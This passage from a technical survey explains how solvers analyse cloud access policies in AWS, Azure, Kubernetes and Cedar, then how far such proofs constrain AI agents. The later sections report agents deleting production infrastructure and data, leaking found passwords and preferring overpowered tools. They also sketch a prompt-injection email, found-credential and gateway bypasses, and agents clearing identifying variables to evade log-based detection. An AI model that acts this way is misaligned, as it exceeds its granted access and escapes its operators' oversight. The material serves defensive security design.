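Roles in Microsoft's Azure can contain both wildcards and exceptions. A role lists the operations it allows, called Actions, and the operations it subtracts from them, called NotActions. If L(w) is the set of operations that match a pattern w, then a role with the action A and the exceptions n₁ to nₘ grants:

L(A) \ (L(n₁) ∪ L(n₂) ∪ … ∪ L(nₘ))

Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, presents a program called Belshazaar that computes this set. (RBAC stands for role-based access control.) Azure's catalog of operations is finite and had 15,481 entries in June 2025, so Belshazaar can go through it and keep the ones that match. For example, a role might allow Microsoft.AAD/\* except for operations that end in "read" or "delete". That leaves five operations:

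- domainServices/write
- domainServices/oucontainer/write
- domainServices/providers/Microsoft.Insights/diagnosticSettings/write
- register/action
- unregister/action

An exception is weaker than an AWS deny because it only removes permissions from its own role. If one role excludes reading but a second role allows it, someone with both roles can still read.

Wildcards can also match more operations than intended. For example, Microsoft.Dev\*finitions/read matches environment definitions in Microsoft.DevCenter, but also log definitions in Microsoft.Devices, a different service. To see how often this could happen, Parisel made 40 patterns from each operation in the catalog by replacing random parts of its name with a wildcard. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly kept the half with the widest reach and altered them to make new ones. The search excluded obvious cases such as Microsoft.\*. For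 about half of the operations, it found a pattern that matched operations in more than one service.

This result shows only what customers could write by mistake, because Parisel searched for the worst patterns and didn't examine any customers' roles. Microsoft's built-in roles don't put wildcards in the middle of a name, but customers can in theirs. According to Parisel, Azure's tools give customers little help in seeing what a wildcard covers.

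### Kubernetes, and what makes a language hard to analyze

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running packaged software on a group of machines. Its role-based permissions have no deny rules, so a program can find a user's direct permissions by adding up the grants. The command "kubectl auth can-i" checks a single request. Indirect access is harder to find, because somebody who can start a program can often choose which identity it runs under and so use that identity's permissions.

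The main differences between the languages are:

| Language | Denies | Wildcards | Basic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access policies | override every allow | match text of any length | solver |
| Google allow policies | none, but separate deny policies exist | none in the bindings | walk up the tree |
| Azure roles | exceptions within one role | match a finite catalog | go through the catalog |
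| Kubernetes roles | none | match everything of one kind | add up the grants |

Inheritance alone adds little difficulty because it only means reading more policies. Denies add more, and the hardest problems combine denies with wildcards over unlimited text. Conditions can make any of these languages harder to analyze, since access may depend on the time or origin of the request. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that a program should pass the question to a tool such as Zelkova if it can't list all the possible requests.

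### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

Cedar is AWS's open-source policy language for applications. It doesn't control access to AWS itself. Developers use it to decide who can do what in their own software, such as a photo-sharing site. As on AWS, a request needs at least one matching permit, and any matching forbid overrides it. This policy lets the staff of a course download its files:

```
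permit(principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
when { principal in resource.course.staff };
```

The policy refers to the application's data, which records each file's course and each course's staff, rather than naming individual people or courses. A separate schema lists the types of data, and a validator uses it to reject policies with errors such as a misspelled attribute.

Cedar's designers left out several features to make analysis easier:

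- There are no general loops, so a policy can refer to only a limited number of users, groups and resources.
- Policies can multiply a number by a constant but not by another unknown number. Numbers in Cedar have 64 bits, so such products would still be decidable, but solvers tend to be slow on them.
- No type of user or resource can be a subtype of another. The translation therefore knows the exact type of every value.
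- The only special character in text patterns is \*.
- Policies can't change any data, so the order in which the engine evaluates them doesn't affect the decision.

The lack of loops helps when analyzing groups, which can belong to other groups. Suppose a policy requires group A to be in group B and group B to be in group A. No request can satisfy it because Cedar doesn't allow circular membership. Without that constraint, a solver would treat the circular membership as possible and raise a false alarm. Stating the constraint as a rule about every possible group would make the problem undecidable.

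*Cedar* describes a way around this: the translation adds rules only for the teams that the policy mentions. If anc(A) is the set of all groups that contain A, directly or indirectly, the rules here are:

1. A ∉ anc(A) and B ∉ anc(B).
2. If B ∈ anc(A), then anc(B) ⊆ anc(A).
3. If A ∈ anc(B), then anc(A) ⊆ anc(B).

The policy requires B ∈ anc(A) and A ∈ anc(B). By the second rule, everything in anc(B) is also in anc(A), including A itself. This contradicts the first rule, so the solver correctly reports that no request satisfies the policy. A policy without loops mentions only finitely many teams, so a finite list of such rules is always enough. On policies for three sample applications, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

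### Comparing two Cedar policies

Cedar Analysis is a toolkit that compares versions of Cedar policies. The example in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* is a photo-sharing application whose users can view and comment on their own photos, as well as on any PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. With O for "the user owns the photo", I for "it is a PNG or JPEG file" and V for "it is private", the original policy is:

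O ∨ (I ∧ ¬V)

To make the policy easier to read, a developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for PNG and JPEG files, and a forbid for private files. The new version is:

(O ∨ I) ∧ ¬V

The two formulas look similar, but they differ for private photos:

| Photo | Original grants access if | New version grants access if |
|---|---|---|
| not private | O ∨ I | O ∨ I |
| private | O | never |

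Cedar Analysis finds no request that only the new version allows, but it finds one that only the old version allows, which is an owner's request to view their own private photo. It therefore reports the new version as less permissive. The developer can fix this by deleting the forbid and adding the exception for private files to the second permit. The tool then reports the versions as equivalent. A reviewer who looked only for new access would have approved the faulty version.

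The toolkit also checks a single set of policies for likely mistakes, without users having to write a requirement. For instance, it finds permits that have no effect because another permit already covers them or a forbid cancels them.

Each comparison covers all the data the schema allows, not just the data in the application's database today. A proof therefore stays valid when people join or leave a group, but a counterexample may involve data that the application would never create.

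By 2024, Cedar's designers had proved on paper that the translation to SMT was correct. AWS has since proved it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. There is no published proof of this kind for Zelkova. The proof is about a model of Cedar, while the engine that makes the decisions is a separate program written in Rust, so AWS's conclusion that the results "exactly match" how policies behave in production is slightly too strong. The developers compare the model and the engine on randomly generated inputs, and by 2024 their testing had found nearly two dozen bugs. Outsiders can repeat these tests because Cedar is open source, unlike AWS's own authorization engine.

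### CloudSec and IAM Lens

CloudSec makes Zelkova's method available for other systems. A developer describes a type of policy as a list of fields, such as a user name, a file path and an operation. CloudSec turns the policies into formulas for Z3 or cvc5, so the developer doesn't need to know SMT.

Its creators at the University of Texas at Austin tried it on Tapis, a platform that gives researchers access to storage and computing. They generated more than 3,000 policies from the permissions in one project. They then proved that only users with a certain administrator role could read and write files in a protected folder. They also proved that the public could see only those result files that end in .png. Tapis's own authorization service can't prove such properties because it checks one user and one resource at a time.

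Some of the proofs were beyond one solver or the other, so the program had to use both. *CloudSec* gives two small examples of questions that made a solver hang:

| Question | Z3 | cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pattern /\* cover everything that /sys1\* covers? | hung | proved it |
| If a user can do anything in a folder except PUT and POST, can they GET two files there? | proved it | hung |

The answer to both is obviously yes. The tests date from 2023 and newer versions may do better, but the results illustrate why Zelkova runs several solvers at once.

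IAM Lens, by David Kerber, is another tool that customers can run themselves. Parisel describes it as a way to evaluate AWS policies offline.

### Counting requests

Quacky, an open-source tool for AWS and Azure policies, counts requests to measure how much more one policy allows than another. A comparison without counting can show only that one allows more. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) defines the permissiveness of a policy as the number of requests it allows, which is the number of solutions to its formula. Comparing two policies means counting the requests that only the first allows and those that only the second allows.

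Consider the exam policies X and Y again, with three possible readers (a student, a teaching assistant and an anonymous visitor) and three files (the exam, the answers and the class roster). There are nine possible requests to read a file:

| Requests allowed by | Number |
|---|---|
| X | 3 |
| Y | 8 |
| X but not Y | 0 |
| Y but not X | 5 |

The zero means X implies Y, as the solver proved earlier. The five means replacing X with Y would more than double the number of allowed requests.

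With wildcards, the count depends on how long a name can be. If names consist of lower-case letters, the pattern a\* matches 1 + 26 + 26² = 703 names of up to three letters, but 18,279 names of up to four. So a count is useful mainly for comparison with another count under the same length limit. Like PolicySummarizer's similarity score, it also gives every request the same weight, so the visitor's request for the answers counts no more than Y's other extra requests.

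### Can a language model understand a policy?

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* tests this on 587 AWS policies, most of which are altered versions of 41 policies from user forums. For each policy, the models predicted whether each of 20 requests would be allowed. Ten should have been allowed, so guessing would be right half the time. The reasoning models were right 59% to 68% of the time.

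The models also had to explain each policy in words and then rebuild it from the explanation alone. The best, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy in 94% of cases, while the worst reasoning model did so in 36%. Grok 3 got only 68% of the requests right, so it may have restated the statements accurately without working out what they allow together. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

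The study's tool is a newer version of PolicySummarizer, which was described earlier. Instead of samples of allowed names, it gives the language model the complete regular expression, which can be thousands of characters long, and keeps the best of five attempts:

| Policies | Number | Exact summary | Little or no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 546 | 497 | 27 |
| Azure | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Google Cloud | 100 | 94 | 5 |

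The summaries had an average similarity of 0.93, but nearly all were either exactly right or almost completely wrong. The similarity check catches the wrong ones. The Azure and Google policies combined built-in roles with random users and resources, so they may be simpler than the policies real customers write.

The study also asked 41 engineers and graduate students to review policies, first by reading the policy text and then with the tool's summaries:

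| Task | Correct from the text | Correct with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| List everything that a policy allows | 25 | 41 |
| Give an example of unintended access | 29 | 35 |
| Say what access a change added | 18 | 39 |
| Say what access a change removed | 16 | 38 |

In the last two tasks, the old and new policies were equivalent, so the right answer was "none", but more than half of the participants thought the policies differed. Zelkova's two-way comparison would also have solved these tasks, but not the first two.

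Everyone did each task from the text first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. By the study's estimate, practice could account for all of the gain in the second task and about half in each of the others. The rest of the gain supports the idea behind Access Analyzer's findings, that people judge access more accurately from a description of it than from the policy.

### Information that travels between devices

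Even if every permission is correct, information can still end up in the wrong place. Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026), in *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)*, study this problem for AWS IoT Core, which connects devices such as locks and sensors. (IoT stands for "internet of things".) Each device logs in with a certificate, and policies on the certificate determine on which topics it can publish and receive messages. Their tool, IoT:Poker, works in three steps:

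1. For each pair of certificates, ask a solver whether there is a topic on which the first can publish and the second can receive.
2. If there is, draw a link from the devices that use the first certificate to those that use the second.
3. Follow the links to find every device that information could reach.

The third step is the same as computing a closure of principals, but here a link means "can send a message to" instead of "can act as".

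Ceragioli and colleagues tested IoT:Poker on a made-up building with 17 devices. They required that information from the first-floor lock stay within that floor's entry system. The tool found a path from the lock to a presence sensor, and from there to a light bulb on the second floor.

The bulbs' policy doesn't prevent this. It allows each bulb to subscribe only to topics that end in its own name, but a device chooses its name when it connects, and in a subscription the character # stands for any topic. An attacker who takes over the second-floor bulb can connect under the name "#" and also receive the messages meant for the first-floor bulb. An analyzer that treated # as an ordinary character would miss this attack.

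To test the tool's speed, Ceragioli and colleagues assigned 258 real policies from various manufacturers to simulated devices. Building the graph took less than 64 seconds, and answering 1,000 questions about it took less than a tenth of a second. The experiment doesn't show how often real networks leak information, because the combinations of devices were random. The tool also assumes that a device may pass on anything it receives, which is right for a device an attacker controls but may cause false alarms for other devices.

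### The tools compared

| Tool | Input | Question | Coverage | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Policy Analyzer | allow policies within a scope | Who has what access to which resources? | all bindings in the scope | impersonation, if switched on |
| NuSMV, as used by Gouglidis and colleagues | hand-written rules and a requirement | Do the rules meet the requirement? | listed members and resources | no |
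| Belshazaar | an Azure action and its exceptions | Which operations does it grant? | the whole catalog | no |
| kubectl auth can-i | permissions in a Kubernetes cluster | Is this request allowed? | one request | no |
| Cedar Analysis | Cedar policies and a schema | Do two versions differ, and do any permits have no effect? | all requests and all data | no |
| CloudSec | policies of a type the developer defines | Does one set of policies imply another? | all requests, up to a length limit | no |
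| Quacky | AWS or Azure policies | How many requests does a policy allow? | all requests, up to a length limit | no |
| PolicySummarizer | AWS, Azure or Google policies | Which resources does a policy open, and how do two policies differ? | all resource names, with a length limit for the similarity check | no |
| IoT:Poker | certificates and their IoT policies | Can information get from one device to another? | all topics and device names | yes |

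## Does a proof about cloud policies limit what an AI agent can do?

An agent is an AI system that works on a task by calling tools and services with credentials it has received. If one of those credentials is a cloud role, a solver may be able to prove, for example, that the role can never delete a database table. The proof covers only what the agent does through that role, and many agents can also act in other ways.

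### What the proof covers

Let S be the set of principals in the analysis, Πₜ the policies at time t, and B the largest set of requests that these principals should be able to make. The proof has this form:

For every request q, if q comes from a principal in S and the engine grants q under Πₜ, then q is in B.

It applies to an agent's next action under three conditions:

- The agent sends the request as a principal in S.
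- The request goes to a service that asks AWS's engine for a decision.
- The policies are still those in Πₜ.

If one of these conditions fails, the statement is still true, but it has no bearing on the action.

### Why the method suits agents

Zelkova's formula has no variable for why a request was sent, so a proof covers pointless and destructive requests as well as sensible ones. The proof therefore holds whether an agent understands its task, misunderstands it, or follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page.

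Tests of an agent's behavior can't offer this guarantee. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that in simulated tasks where a tool with few privileges was enough, agents built on many mainstream models often chose a more powerful tool or switched to one after a temporary failure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time. A better model might do this less often, but an agent can't use the powerful permission through a role that lacks it.

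*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same case for withholding credentials. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons, so the limit should hold as agents become more capable. This argument is right as long as the agent can't get the credential elsewhere.

Unnecessary permissions are also riskier when an agent holds them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and it notes that excess permissions persist because their holders mostly never use them. An employee who could delete a production server but has no reason to will usually leave it alone, but an agent looking for any way to finish its task might delete it. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a survey of failures by the security vendor Cyera, lists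 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker.

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 may be an example. According to the Financial Times, as summarized by LeadDev, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and re-created an environment, which interrupted the AWS Cost Explorer service for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account, blaming a misconfigured role rather than AI and arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Either way, the role allowed more than it should have, which policy analysis can detect if somebody specifies what the role must not do. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

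### Limits that the agent can't lift

An agent may run for hours while people and other programs edit policies, so a proof about all the current policies can soon be out of date. A proof about a cap stays valid longer. Let C be the requests that the cap allows, F the requests that the agent must never make, and N the requests that the other policies grant, now or later. If a solver proves that C ∩ F is empty, then C ∩ N ∩ F is empty too, whatever N is. The organization has to repeat the proof only when the cap changes.

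In AWS, an account's administrator can give a user AdministratorAccess, a policy that allows every action on every resource, but the user still can't do anything that a service control policy (SCP) blocks.

The agent must not be able to remove or change the cap. AWS's *DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary* warns that deleting a role's boundary might increase the role's permissions, and AWS's *PutRolePermissionsBoundary* describes an action that replaces one boundary with another. F should therefore include both actions on the agent's own role. Even then, an agent that can create roles might create one without a boundary and assume it. An SCP would still apply, because it covers new roles in the account as well as existing ones.

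If a boundary is the only limit, it should explicitly deny the forbidden actions instead of leaving them out, because of the exception for role sessions described earlier.

SCPs don't limit service-linked roles or any role in the management account, and customers can't set a permissions boundary on a service-linked role. An organization that wants to cap an agent should therefore run it under an ordinary role in a member account.

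### How much access AWS gives its own agents

AWS (2026) released the FinOps Agent as a preview in June 2026. The agent looks for ways to reduce a customer's cloud bill and investigates sudden cost increases. It can also open tickets in the project tracker Jira and post its findings to the messaging service Slack.

One of its policies, AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy, named 239 actions across 41 services in November 2026, according to IAMTrail's *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy* (2026). Here it is next to three other policies that AWS has written for use with agents:

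| Policy | Purpose | Actions listed | A permission that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy | runs the FinOps Agent | 239 | read the settings of every Lambda function |
| FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy, version 5 | gives the FinOps Agent's role access to data | about 140 | search the account's logs |
| Sample policy in AWS's setup guide | replaces FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy | about 80 | search the account's logs |
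| AgentRegistryFullAccess | manages AWS's registry of agents | 23 | read every secret in Secrets Manager |

The number of actions is a poor measure of risk. IAMTrail rates the policy with 239 actions as a medium risk, because function settings often contain credentials. IAMTrail's *AgentRegistryFullAccess* (2026) rates the one with 23 as a high risk, because it lets its holder read secrets without conditions. One of the 23 entries is a wildcard, agent-registry:\*, so this policy can come to allow more actions without being edited, as ReadOnlyAccess can.

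A solver can answer more useful questions, such as whether the FinOps Agent can change anything. AWS's *FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy* (2026) suggests that it can change little. Nearly all of the policy's roughly 140 actions read data. The others start analyses and log searches, or edit automation rules. A condition restricts those edits to rules that the FinOps service manages in the customer's account. With a suitable upper bound, Zelkova could prove that the policy allows no changes to servers, databases or files.

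The same proof would not show where the data goes after the agent reads it. If the agent searches the logs and posts a customer's name to Slack, AWS's engine checks only the search.

Customers have some control over this access. The setup wizard attaches FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy, which AWS edits without asking customers and which reached version 5 within four months. Customers can instead copy the sample policy from the guide, which starts with about 80 actions, and only they can add more. They can also remove actions, according to AWS. For example, without permission to look up logged events, the agent still reports on costs and detects anomalies, but it can't trace a sudden cost increase to the change that caused it.

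Customers may have no such control over the FinOps policy with 239 actions. Its name resembles that of another AWS policy, CostOptimizationHubServiceRolePolicy. According to AWS's *CostOptimizationHubServiceRolePolicy* (2023), that policy belongs to a service-linked role, and customers can't attach it to their own roles. If the FinOps policy works the same way, neither an SCP nor a boundary can limit it. A solver could still show what the policy allows, but a customer who objected to those permissions might have to stop using the agent.

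### One agent with three credentials

Suppose the university's computer science department uses an agent to maintain a course website. The agent has three credentials:

- A cloud role, site-agent, can read and write the files under cs240/site/ and do nothing else on AWS.
- A token for a code-hosting service can change all the department's code.
- A password for the course database lets the agent read and edit every table, including the grades.

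The department uses a solver to prove that site-agent can't read Answer.pdf or delete the database server. The proof covers only part of what the agent might do:

| Possible action | System that decides | Does the proof limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read Answer.pdf as site-agent | AWS's engine | yes, the engine would deny it |
| Delete the database server as site-agent | AWS's engine | yes, the engine would deny it |
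| Replace the website with a blank page | AWS's engine | no, the policy allows it |
| Change a grade | the database | no |
| Delete the department's code | the code host | no |
| Publish the answers through the grader function | the code host, then AWS's engine | no |

The last row combines two systems. A pipeline takes code from the code host and deploys it to AWS under its own role. The agent could use its token to change grader's code so that grader, the function that marks homework, copies the answers to the website. The pipeline would then deploy the change, and grader would read Answer.pdf under grader-role, which allows this. This resembles the student programmer's chain described earlier, but no AWS policy mentions the token, so an analyzer of AWS policies would miss the link unless somebody added it by hand.

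The database has a similar gap. AWS's engine decides whether a principal may delete the server, but a program that logs in with a password sends its commands directly to the database, which checks them against its own list of permissions. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* describes a security vendor's demonstration in which an agent that was supposed to close a ticket deleted a table in a production database. A check for dynamodb:DeleteTable would not prevent this in the university's database, because deleting a table there doesn't send a request to AWS.

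The department therefore needs to limit the agent in each system, by giving it a code-hosting token that works only for the website's code and a database user that can't edit grades. With these two changes, the agent couldn't take any of the last three actions with its own credentials. It could still replace the website with a blank page, because that uses the same permission as its normal work.

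### What happened at PocketOS

In April 2026, an outside token caused this kind of problem for the startup PocketOS, which kept its database on the hosting service Railway. According to its founder, as ITPro reports, an agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. While trying to fix it, the agent used an API token to delete live infrastructure in nine seconds.

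Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found the token on the user's computer and used it to delete a production storage volume. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, but this one was for the whole account. Abdelwahab partly blames Railway's own setup process, which didn't make clear which kind to choose.

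A proof about AWS policies would not have applied to this deletion. A similar analysis of Railway's permissions would have shown that the token could delete production data, but only if somebody had known the agent could reach the token.

Railway restored the deleted database and changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. The ability to recover deleted data protects customers even when the permissions are wrong.

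### Credentials that the agent finds

An agent can also act outside the proof's scope without leaving AWS. If site-agent finds an administrator's access key in a file and uses it, the engine evaluates the request as the administrator's. The proof about site-agent is still correct, but it doesn't cover this request because the administrator is not a principal in S.

Agents come across credentials in ordinary work. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file while reviewing code. It read the computer's settings in full and exposed passwords that were in use. It repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions.

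Old access keys make such finds more useful because they can still work long after a role's temporary credentials would have expired. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

A proof about the resource instead of the agent is much harder to escape this way. The department could prove that nobody except the teaching assistants and grader-role can read Answer.pdf:

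For every request q to read Answer.pdf, if the engine grants q, then q comes from tas or grader-role.

This covers every principal, so it doesn't matter whose key the agent finds, unless the key belongs to one of these two roles or lets the agent change a policy or the grader function. But the analysis has to include every policy that could give anyone access to the file, whereas a proof about one agent needs only the policies that apply to that agent.

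### Several agents with one role

A proof about a role covers the combined permissions of all the agents that use it. Suppose one agent summarizes the library's spending and another summarizes the computer science department's, and both use the same role. The role needs access to both sets of data, so no proof about the role can rule out the library's agent reading the department's bills.

Following AWS's setup guide for the FinOps Agent creates this situation by default. The trust policy on the agent's role allows any FinOps agent in the account to use it. AWS explains how to restrict the role to one agent, but customers can do this only after creating the agent, because the policy needs its ID. The service also labels each session with the user who made the request, so the activity log shows on whose behalf an agent acted. This helps with investigations but doesn't reduce what the role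 can do.

Many organizations lack even that record. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 68% of respondents couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sells access management for software, commissioned the survey.

An agent with its own role can still have too much access if the role is too broad. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, examined a starter toolkit for AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. The toolkit's default roles allowed each agent to read the memories of every other agent in the account. After Unit 42 reported this, AWS added a warning to its documentation and said nobody should use these roles in production.

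Policy analysis suits this problem well because the excess permissions come from wildcards in the roles' policies. A check for access to another agent's memory should catch them before anyone deploys the agent. Such policies may be common. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), another security vendor's study, found that in 18% of organizations, AWS's AI services can take on roles with seriously excessive permissions.

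### Changes during a task

Access Analyzer can take from half an hour to a day to detect a change in access, but an agent can act on the change within seconds. If an administrator mistakenly gives site-agent permission to delete files, the agent may delete them before Access Analyzer reports a finding.

The engine doesn't have this delay, because it evaluates the policies again for every request. If an administrator removes a permission, the agent's requests that need it fail once the change has spread, even in the middle of a task. Access outside AWS may continue, because deleting site-agent's role doesn't change the database password or the code-hosting token.

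Stopping an agent may not stop the other agents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls those that keep running "orphaned instances". It recommends that a change in permissions interrupt agents during a task, instead of taking effect only at the next check before a task starts. If the orphaned instances use AWS roles, a new deny statement blocks their AWS requests even during a task. To cut off their access to other systems, somebody has to find out which credentials they hold.

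### The confused deputy

So far, the agent has done something the proof didn't cover. An agent can also cause harm with a request that the department intended to allow, if it makes the request on behalf of the wrong party.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a file called STAT, so the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory. Users could also choose a file where the compiler would save debugging information. One user chose BILL, a file in the compiler's directory that held the company's billing records. The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

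Hardy traces the error to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own permission, which it needed for the statistics, and the user's permission, which it should have used for the debugging information. It had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to apply.

This is a problem of ambient authority, meaning that all of a program's permissions apply to every request it makes, whatever its purpose. The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others, and confused because it used its own authority for a user's purpose.

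Narrower permissions reduce the damage but don't remove the confusion. If the compiler could write only to STAT, the billing records would be safe, but a user could still name STAT and overwrite the statistics. A solver would correctly report that the compiler can write to STAT, since the compiler needs that access to record statistics.

Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without access to BILL would have no capability for BILL to give.

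Agents have the same problem. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) compares Hardy's two masters to both the person who installed a coding agent and whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. The agent may read secrets, run commands and open network connections under one identity. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the result as an authorized agent being used in a way that was not intended.

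### What a solver can still find

Policy analysis can detect one form of the problem in advance. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to access something for a user who lacks that permission. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If R is the set of pairs of principals and resources where access is allowed, the definition is:

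(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

When AWS policies govern both the agent and the user, a solver can check whether the agent can do anything the user can't. Let A be the formula for what the agent may do and U the formula for what the user may do, with the same unknown action and resource in both. The solver searches for a solution to A ∧ ¬U. If it finds none, the agent can't do anything on AWS for this user that the user couldn't do alone. If it finds one, that is a warning but not proof of a mistake, because people often use an agent to get a limited service from data they can't see in full.

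An ordinary policy condition can also prevent some cases if the request context shows on whose behalf the deputy is acting. For example, the FinOps Agent's trust policy allows the FinOps service to take on the role only for an agent in the customer's own account. Without that condition, another customer might be able to get the service to use the role. Because the request context includes the account number, a solver can prove that the policy excludes such requests.

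The search for A ∧ ¬U doesn't catch misuse of a permission that the user has. Suppose a professor and an agent that helps with the professor's email are both allowed to delete the course website. A student sends the professor an email with a hidden instruction to delete the site. If the agent obeys, both A and U allow the request, so the solver finds nothing. The same request would be fine if the professor had asked for it.

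*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two graphs that hold the missing information. One records who has passed authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it can go. An email inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains text that strangers wrote. A system has to consult both graphs to decide whether the deletion is legitimate.

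An AWS access policy can't distinguish a student's emailed instruction to an AI agent from a professor's if both lead to the same deletion request. The request context doesn't include the email, so no change to the policy's wording can separate the two.

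## Which checks on agents' permissions are on offer, and what do they prove?

In December 2026, at its annual re:Invent conference, AWS announced two features that address some of these problems. IAM for agents gives each agent its own identity. Greenlight checks the rules that a company sets for its agents and blocks tool calls that break them. Both are in preview. AWS already had two related products, a policy feature for agents' tools and a check on what language models write:

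| Feature | Input | Question | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM for agents | an identity template and the features of a running program | Which agent is this? | when the agent gets a credential |
| Policy in AgentCore | rules in Cedar and one tool call | Do the rules permit this call? | at every call |
| Greenlight | rules and the tools an agent can call | Can any order of calls break a rule? | before a rule takes effect, with enforcement at every call |
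| Automated Reasoning checks | rules and a text | Does the text agree with the rules? | after a model writes the text |

### An identity for each agent

When the library's agent and the computer science department's agent share a role, no proof about the role can show that one is kept out of the other's data. IAM for agents solves this by giving each agent its own identity. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that AWS compares an identity template with the features of the environment where a program runs, then issues a short-lived credential. The identities follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The preview supports agents on AgentCore and programs on AWS's Kubernetes service.

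The credential is either a signed token, which lasts at most an hour, or a certificate, which lasts 12 hours by default. Administrators can shorten the certificate's life to as little as one hour. Someone who steals a credential can do whatever the agent is allowed to do until it expires, but that is far better than an access key that still works after three years.

Giving each agent its own identity lets an administrator write a separate policy for each agent, which a solver can then examine, but the identity doesn't limit anything by itself.

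Many agents run on an engineer's laptop and use the engineer's own access. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows how to tell the agent's actions from the engineer's in AWS's activity logs. Coding agents usually identify themselves when they start a tool. Claude Code, for example, sets an environment variable that contains its session ID. A company's login service can add this information to the token it issues, and a recent AWS feature copies it into the logs. Steele remarks that agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide. The method works for finding out which agent deleted a bucket by mistake, but a detector that relies on these variables would miss an agent that cleared them first.

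Agents are also resources that others can call. AWS gives the example of a software company whose customer service agent serves two other companies. A resource-based policy on the agent specifies who may call it. Calls from another account follow the same rule as Ace's request to the photo bucket. IAM Access Analyzer reports external access for 15 resource types, but agents aren't among them.

### One tool call through a gateway

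An AgentCore gateway sits between agents and their tools. AWS says AgentCore's policy feature intercepts all agent traffic through the gateway and evaluates each request before the agent can use the tool. Customers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's policy language for applications. S&P Global's *Security at re:Invent 2025* (2026) notes that they can also describe a rule in plain language and have AWS turn it into Cedar.

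Suppose the university's fees office uses an agent that can pay refunds. A simplified rule might be:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { principal.office == "fees" && context.amount <= 200 };
```

A clerk asks the agent to refund a student's lab fee of $150. The call then goes through four steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway the name of the tool, "refund", and its arguments, which are the student and the amount.
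2. The gateway turns this into a Cedar request. The clerk is the principal, the tool is the action, and the amount is part of the context.
3. The Cedar engine finds a matching permit and no matching forbid.
4. The gateway passes the call to the tool, which pays the money using its own credentials.

Other calls have different results:

| Agent acts for | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fees clerk | refund $150 | allowed |
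| fees clerk | refund $500 | blocked, the amount is too high |
| library clerk | refund $150 | blocked, wrong office |
| fees clerk | change a grade | blocked, no rule permits it |

No AWS access policy could enforce the $200 limit. If the refund tool is a Lambda function, AWS's engine determines only whether the gateway may run it. The amount is in the function's input, which isn't part of the request context. What the tool does in step 4 also isn't visible to the gateway.

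Using Cedar makes it possible to prove facts about all calls, rather than only check each call as it is made. A solver can show that the rules permit no request for more than $200, whoever makes it. AWS says it uses Cedar's mathematical analysis at several points in the gateway's workflow. The university still has to judge whether $200 is the right limit, because no such proof can establish that.

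### Ways around the gateway

AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) emphasizes that the controls operate outside the agent's code. The gateway therefore still enforces its rules when a hidden instruction has misled the agent. But the gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also holds a cloud role that can run the refund function, it can call the function directly and refund $5,000. A database password would let it change the payment records without calling any tool.

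Access policies can close the first of these routes. The university could allow only the gateway's role to run the function, and a solver could then prove:

For every request q to run the refund function, if the engine grants q, then q comes from the gateway's role.

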